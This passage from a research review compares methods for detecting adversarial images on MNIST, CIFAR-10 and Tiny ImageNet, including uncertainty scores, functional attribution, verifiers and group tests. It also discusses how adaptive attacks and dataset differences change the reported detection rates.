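On Tiny ImageNet, SFAD rejected 16.4% of clean images but only 7.6% of white-box PGD images. This is worse than flagging images at random, which would reject the same share of both. When the PGD images were made with a substitute network, SFAD rejected 57.9% of them. Those images still fooled the classifier, but the attack could not directly raise that classifier's confidence.

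The dropout-and-density detector shows the reverse pattern. It caught 92.3% of the white-box PGD images on CIFAR-10, but its training images came from the same attack on the same network. In the gray-box test, its detection rate fell to 1.9%. The rate for LID, which was trained in the same way, fell almost as far. False positive rates are the same in both tests, which suggests that nobody retrained the detectors between them. Both detectors had apparently learned to detect strong attacks on one particular network, and they missed the milder errors caused by transferred images.

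### Six uncertainty-aware models and the geometry of the data

Penrod, Termotto and colleagues (2022), in *Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry*, compared a wider range of uncertainty methods: a Bayesian neural network, MC dropout, a deep ensemble, DUQ, SWAG and SNGP. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) fits a normal distribution to the weights a network passes through late in training, then samples from it. SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) is a single network designed to become less certain as an input moves away from the training data.

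The experiments used MNIST and two artificial two-dimensional datasets. In "half moons", two crescent-shaped classes spread out in both dimensions. In the other, clusters lie mostly along a line, to mimic how natural images are thought to occupy a thin surface in a much larger space.

For half moons and MNIST, Penrod and colleagues trained a substitute network to imitate each model and ran PGD on the substitute. They reported accuracy under attack in tables but uncertainty only in plots, so their rankings reflect how well the models resist attacks more than how well they detect them.

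| Model | Accuracy under attack, half moons | Accuracy under attack, MNIST | Average Euclidean size of the change, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 36.9% | 90.4% | 3.3 |
| Bayesian neural network | 39.9% | 90.2% | 2.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 39.6% | 85.9% | 10.9 |
| SNGP | 36.2% | 85.5% | 4.2 |
| DUQ | 30.6% | 43.5% | 8.7 |
| SWAG | 39.6% | 37.8% | 12.4 |

All six models did similarly badly on half moons, while on MNIST their accuracy ranged from 38% to 90%. But the MNIST attacks changed the images by very different amounts, because their settings were tuned to fool each model's substitute, the imitation available to the attacker, about equally often. SWAG faced changes more than four times as large as the Bayesian network did, so its last place may be weak evidence against it. The ensemble's result is more impressive because the ensemble kept 85.9% accuracy under nearly the largest changes.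 But the attacker had only a single substitute for the ensemble, and an attack on the real networks could be much more effective.

It is also unclear which inference method the Bayesian network used. The main text describes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but the appendix describes an MNIST network trained with a KL penalty, which is characteristic of variational inference.

The experiment with points along a line supports a geometric explanation. The networks in an ensemble made similar predictions near the line but drew their class boundaries in different directions away from it, so a point pushed off the line could cross one network's boundary and stay on the right side of the others. When points moved along the line, all six models were about equally vulnerable. However, these "adversarial" points were random shifts of increasing size, not optimised to fool a model. Results for SWAG, MC dropout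 and the Bayesian network also varied considerably with the random seed used for training.

The best uncertainty measure also changed with the data. On half moons, adversarial points lay near the class boundary and expected entropy picked them out best, while the average KL divergence between pairs of models was better for unfamiliar points. With data along a line, disagreement and predictive entropy were better for adversarial points. Penrod and colleagues conclude that detection by uncertainty is "generally assured" for data on a low-dimensional surface, such as natural images. That conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, since they measured no detection rate. In 2024, Feng and colleagues also found that most Bayesian networks were less uncertain about PGD images, even on MNIST.

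### Unfamiliar images and adversarial images

*Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee, 2020) compared an ordinary network with four alternatives on both tasks: MC dropout, SWAG, a prior network and a joint energy model, which trains a classifier to also model how probable an image is. All five used the same wide residual network design.

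For the first task, they trained each model on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN or FashionMNIST and used predictive entropy to recognise images from other datasets. They measured the change in AUROC relative to the ordinary network, averaged over 12 pairs of datasets. For the second task, they attacked three of the CIFAR-10 networks using ten steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255.

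| Model | Average relative change in AUROC, unfamiliar images | Accuracy under PGD | AUROC, PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | baseline | 1.2% | 0.137 |
| MC dropout | +2.8% | 1.9% | 0.365 |
| SWAG | +6.6% | 0.6% | 0.738 |
| Prior network | +6.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Joint energy model | −8.0% | not tested | not tested |

The ranking on unfamiliar images also depended on the score. Averaged over four scores, the prior network ranked slightly ahead of SWAG. However, it had trained on extra unfamiliar images and classified only 88.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 96.5% for SWAG. Mitros and colleagues therefore preferred SWAG overall.

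MC dropout distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.963, but its AUROC for PGD images was below 0.5, so success on unfamiliar images is a poor guide to detecting attacks. SWAG was the only one of the three methods that was usually less certain about attacked images. But using unusually low entropy in an ordinary network to detect this attack would have given an AUROC of 0.863, which is better than SWAG achieved with high entropy. SWAG's result also comes from a single dataset and a ten-step attack that didn't target uncertainty, and neither Feng and colleagues nor Schweighofer and colleagues included SWAG in their later tests.

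Mitros and colleagues then combined the networks with three defences. One of them, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer. It raised AUROC to 0.998 for both the ordinary network and MC dropout, and to 0.989 for SWAG, but accuracy under attack remained between 1% and 11%. The attack therefore caused errors but left the wrong predictions uncertain. The high AUROC may reflect a weakness in the attack, because switching activations on and off makes the network's output jump and its gradients unreliable. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke k-winners-take-all in 2020 with an attack designed for it.

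The other two defences had mixed effects. One, which trains the network to place its classes far apart in feature space, raised MC dropout's AUROC to 0.857 but lowered SWAG's to 0.704. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, lowered SWAG's AUROC to 0.483.

### Recent detectors that use other signals

Three detectors from 2026 offer a comparison with uncertainty scores. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether a network processes an image in the same way as images known to be clean. Their method has four steps:

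1. Start from the trained weights and take about 2,000 small, noisy gradient steps that stay close to them, which gives a series of slightly different networks.
2. For every image, record the loss of each network, using the class that the original network predicted as the label.
3. Correlate the test image's series of losses with those of trusted clean images.
4. Flag the image if the correlations are weak.

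The samples come from the same kind of procedure that some Bayesian networks use. A Bayesian uncertainty score measures how much the predictions vary between samples, while functional attribution checks whether the losses rise and fall with those of normal images.

On a CIFAR-10 network, AUROC was 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack, 0.888 for a black-box attack that adds coloured squares, and 0.880 for FGSM. PGD was easier to detect than FGSM, the reverse of what usually happens with predictive entropy. These results come from a version that needs all the test images at once. It maps the images by their correlations and scores each one by its distance from the nearest trusted images. Keenan and colleagues think this version benefits partly from correlations among images with the same abnormality, an advantage that would shrink if only one image in a batch were adversarial.

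The adversarial test included no uncertainty score, but the test on recognising unfamiliar images included one, maximum softmax probability. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, maximum softmax probability had a higher AUROC than functional attribution on similar datasets (0.880 against 0.852) but a lower one on very different datasets (0.907 against 0.939).

In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a detector on a network's internal features at four depths and the relationships between them. The detector is meant to remain usable when another classifier replaces the original. They tested it against attacks that try to fool both the new classifier and the detector, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Its average AUROC was 0.915 on CIFAR-10 and 0.877 across CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. A similar detector trained from scratch on the new network averaged 0.840.

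AUROC rose from 0.874 under 20-step PGD to 0.912 under a more elaborate 100-step attack, although a longer attack on the detector should normally make detection harder. The 100-step attack gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector, and the extra steps may have mostly helped it fool the classifier. Other weights might lower the scores.

The third detector uses a second network, the verifier, to check the classifier's answer. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) create the verifier by training a copy of the classifier to recover the correct class from adversarial images. They make these images harder by steering the internal activations they produce towards signatures, which are patterns typical of the target class. At test time, the suspicion score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's chosen class. This is also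 a confidence score, but it comes from a network trained to resist attacks.

When attacks targeted both networks, the verifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was about 0.79 for PGD and for two related attacks it had not trained on. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 39% of the PGD images. Under a Carlini–Wagner-style attack that limits Euclidean distance, AUROC fell to 0.645 and the detection rate fell to 2.7%, below the 5% expected by chance. The signatures contributed little to detection and mainly helped accuracy on clean images.

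The study also directly attacked maximum softmax probability, an energy score computed from all the logits, and two detectors that use internal features. The verifier substantially outperformed all of them when the attacks limited the change to each pixel. Of the three studies, this one gives the most direct evidence that a newer detector beats a simple uncertainty score, although the verifier was trained on attacks and the softmax score was not.

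### Why numbers from different papers can't be ranked together

Putting the CIFAR-10 results in one table seems to produce a clear order:

| Detector | Attack | Does the attack target the detector? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution | PGD | no | 0.982 |
| GraphRectify | average of four attacks, 8/255 | yes | 0.915 |
| Verifier | 80-step PGD, 8/255 | yes | 0.791 |
| SWAG, predictive entropy | 10-step PGD, 0.1 | no | 0.738 |
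| MC dropout, predictive entropy | 10-step PGD, 0.1 | no | 0.365 |

But the rows come from different tests. Functional attribution ranks first, but it was tested against an attacker who ignored the detector, and it could compare all the test images with one another. The verifier might have scored much higher under those conditions. The two entropy scores were tested with a perturbation budget three times the usual size, and GraphRectify and the verifier were both trained on PGD images.

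The choice of images also affects the results. The verifier's test used only images that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack and assigned to the attacker's chosen wrong class after it. Averages depend on which attacks are included. Versions of BIM and PGD made up 10 of the 18 white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 in the 2021 benchmark, and SFAD's average would have been higher with fewer of them.

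Detectors are also hard to compare when papers report different measures. Suppose one paper reports that its detector catches 80% of attacks at a 10% false positive rate, and another reports 60% at 1%. If each detector's scores for clean and adversarial inputs follow normal distributions of equal width, the second detector has the higher AUROC, 0.97 against 0.93, despite its lower reported catch rate.

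The same detector can also score very differently when someone else tests it. Aldahdooh and colleagues put LID's average detection rate on CIFAR-10 above 90% in the original results, but measured an average of 67% in their own white-box tests. They summarised the original papers' results with one to five stars because the networks, datasets and attacks differed too much for a fair numerical comparison.

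### Gaps in the coverage

The 2021 benchmark used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet under one protocol, but it included no Bayesian network other than dropout, and no deep ensembles or Dirichlet-based networks. Studies that compare more uncertainty methods each leave out a dataset. Feng and colleagues and Kopetzki and colleagues didn't test Tiny ImageNet, and Schweighofer and colleagues didn't test MNIST. None of these studies tests the main uncertainty methods on all three datasets under the same conditions, though a less well-known study may have. These comparisons therefore don't show which method is best across the three.

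The table lists the attacks against which these studies measured detection. "Adaptive" means that at least one attack also targeted the detector, and a dash means that none of the studies gives a detection result.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one ordinary network | — | FGSM, BIM, PGD, adaptive | FGSM, PGD | Malinin and Gales; Schweighofer and colleagues; Mitros and colleagues |
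| MC dropout | FGSM, PGD, adaptive | FGSM, BIM, PGD, adaptive | — | Feng and colleagues; Malinin and Gales; Mitros and colleagues |
| Variational inference | FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, adaptive | FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, adaptive | — | Feng and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | FGSM, PGD, adaptive | — | — | Feng and colleagues |
| SWAG | — | PGD | — | Mitros and colleagues |
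| Last-layer Laplace | — | — | — | none |
| Deep ensemble | — | FGSM and PGD on one member | FGSM and PGD on one member | Schweighofer and colleagues |
| Dirichlet-based networks | FGSM, PGD | FGSM, BIM, PGD, adaptive | five static attacks, as part of AEGIS | Kopetzki and colleagues; Malinin and Gales; Boughdiri and colleagues |
| DUQ and SNGP | — | — | — | Penrod and colleagues, accuracy only |
| Dropout and density | white-, gray- and black-box, adaptive | white-, gray- and black-box, adaptive | white-, gray- and black-box | Aldahdooh and colleagues; Carlini and Wagner |
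| SFAD | white-, gray- and black-box | white-, gray- and black-box | white-, gray- and black-box | Aldahdooh and colleagues |
| LID, feature squeezing, MagNet, NSS | white-, gray- and black-box | white-, gray- and black-box | white-, gray- and black-box | Aldahdooh and colleagues |
| DNR | white-, gray- and black-box | white-, gray- and black-box | — | Aldahdooh and colleagues |
| NIC | white- and black-box | white- and black-box | white- and black-box | Aldahdooh and colleagues |
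| Functional attribution | — | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack, black-box | — | Keenan and colleagues |
| GraphRectify | — | adaptive | — | Vashagh and Razavi-Far |
| Signature-guided verifier | — | adaptive | — | Vashagh and Razavi-Far |

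## How far does detection fall when the attack also targets the uncertainty score?

Detection usually falls sharply, often below chance. In 2021, LiBRe, which measures how much sampled Bayesian models disagree about an image's features, had an AUROC of 0.994 on ImageNet against PGD attacks that ignored the uncertainty score. When the attack also lowered the score, AUROC fell to 0.221. Random dropout and tests on groups of images have held up better, though both have limits.

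### Static results as an upper bound

An attacker who knows about the detector can still use any static attack, or switch to another attack on images where it works better. The attacker needs only one altered version of each image that stays within the perturbation budget, fools the classifier and passes the detector, so trying more attacks can only raise the success rate. If a system rejects or correctly classifies 90% of static attack images, it can therefore achieve at most 90% against an informed attacker with the same budget. Published adaptive results are also upper bounds, because the researchers may have missed a stronger attack.

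An adaptive test has to fool the classifier and the detector together. These goals can conflict, and the result depends heavily on how the researcher combines them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner first combined a dropout detector's score and the classifier's output in one objective. The detector still caught 60% of the images, which made it look fairly robust, but the search had made little progress because the two quantities varied on such different scales. A second objective required only that many sampled dropout networks agree on the chosen wrong class, which automatically lowers their variance. That attack succeeded 98% of the time.

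### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their attack minimises Euclidean distance from the original image but sets no fixed limit on it, so a high success rate means little without the distance needed to achieve it. The table gives average distances for the five detectors that increased this distance on at least one dataset.

| Detector | MNIST, no detector | MNIST, evading the detector | CIFAR-10 |
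|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "adversarial" class | 2.05 | 2.26 | less than 5% more |
| Second network that examines the image | 2.05 | 2.31 | less than 5% more |
| Second network that examines internal layers | not tested | not tested | from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Feature density | 2.05 | 3.81 | no extra distance needed |
| Dropout variance | 2.05 | 3.68 | about 5 times more, to 1.1 |

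Dropout variance resisted the attack best overall. Against the static version, it detected 75% of the adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Evading it took a perturbation of 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10, but the relative increase was larger on CIFAR-10, at about 5 times compared with 1.8. Feature density took slightly more perturbation to evade on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it failed even against the static attack.

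The changes to the digits were close to noticeable, while the altered photographs still looked normal. A distance of 1.1, spread evenly over a photograph's 3,072 values, would change each value by about 5/255, less than the usual limit of 8/255.

Dropout makes evasion harder because every prediction uses a different random set of units. The altered image has to fool nearly all possible versions of the network, including ones the attacker never sampled. Carlini and Wagner compare this to fooling a network whose weights the attacker can't see, which on CIFAR-10 took about four times the distance of an ordinary attack.

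For the same reason, hiding the weights added little protection. Of the MNIST images made to evade one dropout network, 90% also evaded another trained on different data. Increasing the average distance by 15%, to 4.23, raised this to 98%.

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, and randomisation the most promising direction for research. But Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that dropout networks were usually less uncertain about PGD images than about clean ones, even without their combined attack, which also targets entropy. The results may differ because the 2017 attack looked for the smallest change that worked, which tends to leave an image near a class boundary, where dropout predictions vary, while PGD continues well past the boundary.

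### LiBRe on ImageNet

In the appendix to *LiBRe* (2021), Deng and colleagues repeated their ImageNet tests with the same settings but added a term to each attack that lowered the uncertainty score. These are the AUROCs for the four attacks whose static results appeared earlier:

| Attack | Static | Also lowering uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Diverse inputs method | 1.000 | 1.000 |
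| PGD | 0.994 | 0.221 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.985 | 0.036 |

Seven of the ten adaptive attacks in the appendix reduced LiBRe's AUROC to between 0.04 and 0.25. LiBRe had an advantage against static PGD, which does not target its uncertainty score, but the adaptive attacks remove that advantage by adding a term that does.

LiBRe probably still detected three of the attacks because they were weak. Two were versions of FGSM, which has only one step to both fool the classifier and lower its uncertainty. The third, the diverse inputs method, computes its gradients on randomly transformed copies of the image, so it may have lowered uncertainty about those copies more than about the image itself. An attacker can choose any of the ten attacks, so the low detection scores matter more than the high ones. However, the appendix doesn't give the classifier's accuracy under these attacks, and some of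 the images with low uncertainty may not have fooled it.

Deng and colleagues conclude that LiBRe would probably fail against an attacker with full access to it, and suggest adversarial training as a remedy. They expect LiBRe to remain effective if its workings stay hidden.

### Attacks that target only the uncertainty

Some attackers don't need to change the model's prediction. If a doctor checks only the scans a model is uncertain about, an attacker could make the model's natural mistakes look certain so that nobody checks them, or make every scan look uncertain and overwhelm the doctor with work. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues studied the first attack on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), with perturbation budgets of up to 8/255. They tested it against MC dropout, ensembles of five networks, and DUQ, which measures an image's distance from the nearest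 class centre.

Raising the probability of the class the model already favoured was usually more effective than directly reducing the variance of the sampled predictions. Raising that probability makes the samples agree and lowers the entropy of their average. Because it reinforces the existing prediction, it left accuracy on clean images unchanged, so the attack could not be detected from a drop in accuracy.

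With a budget of 8/255, the attacks reduced the variance of an ensemble's predictions to about 10⁻⁶, but that of a network trained with dropout only to about 10⁻⁴, although the two started at similar levels. Ledda and colleagues were surprised that the ensemble was the least robust method. One likely reason is that the attacker can use the same five networks that make the final prediction, while dropout draws new versions of the network each time. That would fit the 2017 explanation of dropout's advantage. Ledda and colleagues suggest that using more networks might help. The variances don't show how well either method detects attacks, though, because both could be lower than those of most clean images.

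The 2023 experiments also show that as an attack moves an image towards a wrong class, uncertainty rises near the boundary and then falls as the wrong class becomes dominant. A test that saves the first image to change the prediction may therefore measure uncertainty at its peak. With DUQ, moving an image towards a wrong class's centre both changes the prediction and lowers the uncertainty score, so the attacker doesn't have to choose between the two goals.

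*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes two more general attacks. One moves a chosen average of the model's predictions, such as its class probabilities, towards a target value. The other moves the whole predictive distribution towards a target distribution. Both need only samples from the Bayesian model and their gradients, so they also work without an exact posterior.

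Without an attack, a small variational network trained on MNIST had low entropy on digits and high entropy on images of the letters A to J. Perturbations with a Euclidean size of 0.5 almost eliminated the difference. The usual MNIST limit of 0.3 per pixel allows perturbations about 17 times as large. In this test, causing false alarms by making digits look uncertain was easier than hiding unfamiliar images by making letters look certain. The network had only two hidden layers of ten units each, and larger ones may behave differently.

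Whether secrecy protects a model depends on what the attacker doesn't know. In a regression task on wine quality, Arce and colleagues found that attackers who didn't know the Bayesian network's architecture were almost as successful as those who knew it. But in a simpler task with artificial data, an attacker with a different training set and prior could not raise the model's uncertainty at any budget tested. Neither task used images, so the 2017 transfer test is better evidence that secrecy adds little protection for image models.

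### Does adversarial training steady the uncertainty?

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that networks trained to classify attacked images correctly also have harder-to-manipulate uncertainty. For a two-class problem, let z be the true probability of a class, and let β be how far an attack can shift the network's prediction. They show that the prediction with the lowest worst-case loss is

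α = z − β(2z − 1)

The network's prediction should be closer to an even split than z is. If z is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the network should predict 0.74, which raises entropy from 0.33 to 0.57. An attacker must therefore lower entropy by more to make the image look certain. Making an image look uncertain also becomes harder, because entropy is highest at the class boundary and adversarial training keeps attacks from reaching that boundary. The derivation assumes that training reaches an ideal balance between the attacker and the network, and covers only two classes.

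To test the idea, they used 15 CIFAR-10 networks and eight ImageNet networks from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained models. For each image, they measured the "uncertainty span", the difference between the highest and lowest entropy their attacks could produce. The attacks ran for 150 steps, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

The average span ranged from 0.335 to 0.920 on CIFAR-10, where the maximum entropy is 2.30, and from 1.35 to 2.27 on ImageNet, where the maximum is 6.91. The CIFAR-10 range excludes one network whose gradients were unreliable. Even after the attack that lowered entropy, ten of the CIFAR-10 networks and four of the ImageNet networks were still not overconfident on average.

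These numbers don't show how much adversarial training helped, because the comparison included no ordinarily trained networks. A narrow span can also come from a network that is uncertain about almost every image. The network with the span of 0.335 had one of the highest entropies on clean images and classified only 52.5% of images correctly under attack. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest accuracy under attack, 71.1%, had a slightly wider span of 0.368.

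Ledda and colleagues also tried to disguise pictures of unfamiliar objects from CIFAR-100. The AUROC of entropy fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68 for five of the six CIFAR-10 networks they tested, and from 0.840 to 0.348 for the sixth, which had the widest span of all 15. Most of these adversarially trained networks seem to have done better than the undefended networks in their 2023 experiments, where the strongest attacks made the networks more certain about CIFAR-100 pictures than about CIFAR-10 ones.

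An uncertainty score that changes little when an image is slightly altered makes it harder to hide an ambiguous or unfamiliar image, but it doesn't necessarily expose an adversarial example. If no small change can alter an image's entropy much, a successful attack will barely change it either, so the entropy will give a detector little evidence of the attack. This may be why adversarial training alone didn't improve detection by Dirichlet-based networks in 2020, whereas prior networks trained to be uncertain about attacked images resisted adaptive attacks better.

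### What a strong detector would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) suggests that detectors fail because detection itself is hard, not just because they are poorly designed. A detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it accepts and correctly classifies x, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version of x within ε. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects an image and correctly classifies every altered version of x within ε/2.

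The classifier works as follows when it receives an altered image x′:

1. Run the detector on x′. If it accepts the image, output the class it gives.
2. If it rejects x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and output that image's class.

If x′ is within ε/2 of x, the search in step 2 must succeed, because x itself is within reach and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image, but that image is also within ε/2 of x′, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. The detector is robust at that distance, so any class it gives there must be correct.

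Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

Step 2 makes the classifier impractical. The set of images within ε/2 is far too large to check one by one, and no known search method for neural networks is both efficient and guaranteed to find an accepted image. The system would have to repeat this search for every image the detector rejects.

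Tramèr argues that the result still matters because extra computation isn't known to make classifiers more robust. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images but is less accurate on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data rather than computing power. The construction uses the trained detector unchanged and needs no more data. A claim of 90% robust detection at 8/255 should therefore be as surprising as a claim of 90% robust classification at 4/255, where the best CIFAR-10 network without extra training data reached about 79% in 2021.

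To compare published detectors with classifiers, Tramèr used a cautious estimate of the accuracy each detector implied:

implied accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error on clean images)

This requires a false positive rate and a detection rate at the same threshold, so an AUROC alone isn't enough. The table shows five detectors that appeared earlier in this report:

| Detector | Dataset | Detector's distance | Implied accuracy at half the distance | Best classifier at half the distance, 2021 |
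|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and density | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (Euclidean) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | 4.2 (Euclidean) | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per value | at least 81% | 59% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 per value | at least 96% | 85% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (Euclidean) | at least 67% | 54% |

Twelve of the 14 papers that Tramèr examined reported results that implied a classifier better than any then known, though none of them claimed one. They got these results mainly because most had tested only static attacks.

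The theorem allows for strong detectors, but it shows that one would also be a breakthrough in classification, if we ignore the computation required. Some good detection results are still plausible. A CIFAR-10 detector that missed 10% of attacks, rejected 10% of clean images and misclassified another 5% would imply an accuracy of at least 75%. That was plausible by 2021 standards at a detection budget of 8/255, but at 16/255 it would exceed the 71.1% achieved by the best CIFAR-10 network in the 2024 comparison.

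Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector that is robust at ε, although the detector's accuracy on clean images may drop to the classifier's accuracy under attack. Systems with mathematically guaranteed robustness fit this relationship closely. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier had 39% accuracy at 4/255, and one such detector had 37% at 8/255. Allowing a system to reject images seems to roughly double the perturbation it can withstand.

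### Testing images in groups

Tramèr's theorem concerns decisions about one image at a time. A system that receives many images can instead test whether a group of them differs from normal images. Early attempts were weak. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested a method that compares the average characteristics of two groups, and it missed their static attack in groups of 100 MNIST images and even in a group of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

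*USAD* (2026) measures how widely the classifier's internal features are spread across a group of images and how each image's features vary when random noise is added to it, then combines the two measurements. To set a threshold, USAD pools the new group with clean reference images, reshuffles them into two sets many times, and recalculates the difference between the sets each time. It raises an alarm if the actual difference between the new group and the reference images is larger than 95% of the reshuffled ones, which limits false alarms to 5% of clean groups.

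For the adaptive test, the attack tried to cause errors and reduce the measured difference together, with a budget of 4/255 on a CIFAR-10 network. These are the shares of entirely adversarial groups that each test detected:

| Images in the group | Feature spread alone | Response to noise alone | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.6% | 38.8% | 81.8% |
| 20 | 32.6% | 71.4% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 41.6% | 76.8% | 100% |
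| 40 | 54.6% | 88.2% | 100% |
| 50 | 61.4% | 91.4% | 100% |

Feature spread had detected every group under static PGD, even with ten images, so its detection fell a long way under the adaptive attack. USAD's detection fell much less. Its attacker has to disguise two properties at once, and a small difference in each image adds up over a group. An attacker also can't evade the test just by making every image look unusually certain, because the test responds to feature spread that is too low as well as too high. However, each column comes from a different attack, so USAD's higher scores may partly mean that the attack on the combined test was harder to optimise, and a better attack could lower them.

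Mixing in clean images is a simpler way to evade a group test. With static PGD and groups of 50, *USAD* detected every group in which at least 60% of the images were adversarial. It detected 90% of groups when 40% of the images were adversarial, but only 35% when 20% were. Feature spread alone detected 78% of the groups that were 20% adversarial. Combining this dilution with the adaptive attack would presumably make detection even harder.

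A group alarm doesn't identify which images are adversarial. Images can be ranked for closer inspection by how much each contributes to the difference, but the 5% limit on false alarms applies only to whole groups. USAD can also raise an alarm when harmless changes in the incoming images affect their features, so the reference images have to resemble those the system normally receives.

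## Why do results on MNIST not carry over to CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet?

MNIST differs from CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet in several ways that can change how well uncertainty detects an attack. Its clean images are easier to classify than photographs, attacks on it usually have a much larger perturbation budget, and researchers tend to use smaller networks on it. It has slightly more images than CIFAR-10 (70,000 compared with 60,000), but far fewer classes than CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet and more training images for each class.

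Published comparisons usually change several factors at once. For example, Louizos and Welling suspected in 2017 that dimensionality explained why their Bayesian network was overconfident about adversarial photographs but not about adversarial digits. But the network for photographs was also larger, and it had five classes instead of ten, so the entropy of its predictions couldn't exceed 1.61 nats, compared with 2.30 for the digits.

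### Uncertainty about clean images

A detector works best when clean images have low uncertainty scores, because even a modest rise is then easy to detect. *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software* (Zhang, Du et al., 2020) compared MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the full ImageNet using the same four static attacks: FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Each network was tested with 9,000 correctly classified clean images.

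The table gives two measurements on the clean images. The confidence gap is the difference between the two highest class probabilities with dropout off. Dropout disagreement is the share of dropout passes that predict a different class from the one predicted with dropout off. The last two columns give the range of AUROCs over the four attacks.

| Dataset | Network | Confidence gap, clean | Dropout disagreement, clean | AUROC, predictive entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
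|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 0.990 | 0.31 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.82–0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | NIN | 0.953 | 0.05 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.86–0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 0.945 | 0.07 | 0.84–0.88 | 0.85–0.88 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet | 0.788 | 0.34 | 0.68–0.74 | 0.67–0.72 |

The ordinary network assigned almost complete confidence to its predictions on clean digits and much less to those on clean ImageNet photographs, even though it classified them all correctly. Both dropout scores also detected attacks much less well on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller confidence gap to the harder task.

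However, easy images don't always get low dropout scores. Nearly a third of the dropout passes on clean digits disagreed with the ordinary network, far more than on CIFAR-10. Detection was also no better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. A clean image's uncertainty score therefore depends on the network and its dropout settings as well as on the dataset.

These attacks also left most images close to a class boundary. The average confidence gap on BIM images was below 0.02 for all four networks, so BIM could be detected almost perfectly from the gap alone, even on ImageNet. Attacks that continue past the boundary, such as the 40-step PGD that Feng and colleagues used in 2024, tend to make networks misclassify images with high confidence. The 2020 figures are useful for comparing datasets under mild attacks, but they overstate how well the same scores would detect PGD.

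### Mistakes that look like attacks

A network is often uncertain when it misclassifies a clean image, so a high uncertainty score doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the image. Tests that use only correctly classified images leave out this problem, which grows as the classifier makes more mistakes. In the 2021 benchmark by Aldahdooh and colleagues, the classifiers correctly classified 98.7% of clean MNIST images, 89.1% of CIFAR-10 images and 65% of Tiny ImageNet images.

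Suppose a detector may wrongly flag 5% of 10,000 clean images, or 500 images. At these accuracies, the classifier misclassifies 130 clean MNIST images, so the detector could flag all of them and still have 370 false alarms left. The classifier misclassifies 1,090 clean images on CIFAR-10 and 3,500 on Tiny ImageNet, which is seven times the limit. The uncertainty threshold for Tiny ImageNet must therefore be high enough to leave most of these misclassified images unflagged. The detector will also miss any adversarial image whose prediction is no more uncertain than that of a typical misclassified clean image.

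The same problem lowers AUROC. Suppose a score separates attacks from correctly classified images with an AUROC of 0.90 but can't separate attacks from mistakes at all, which gives 0.50. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the classifier's accuracy:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.1% | 0.86 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 65% | 0.76 |

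The detector recognises attacks equally well in all three rows, so the drop from 0.89 to 0.76 can come entirely from the classifier's mistakes. Schweighofer and colleagues avoided this effect in 2025 by keeping only correctly classified images. This isolates the response to the attack, but it also removes many of the images that would cause false alarms in practice, and more of them from Tiny ImageNet than from CIFAR-10.

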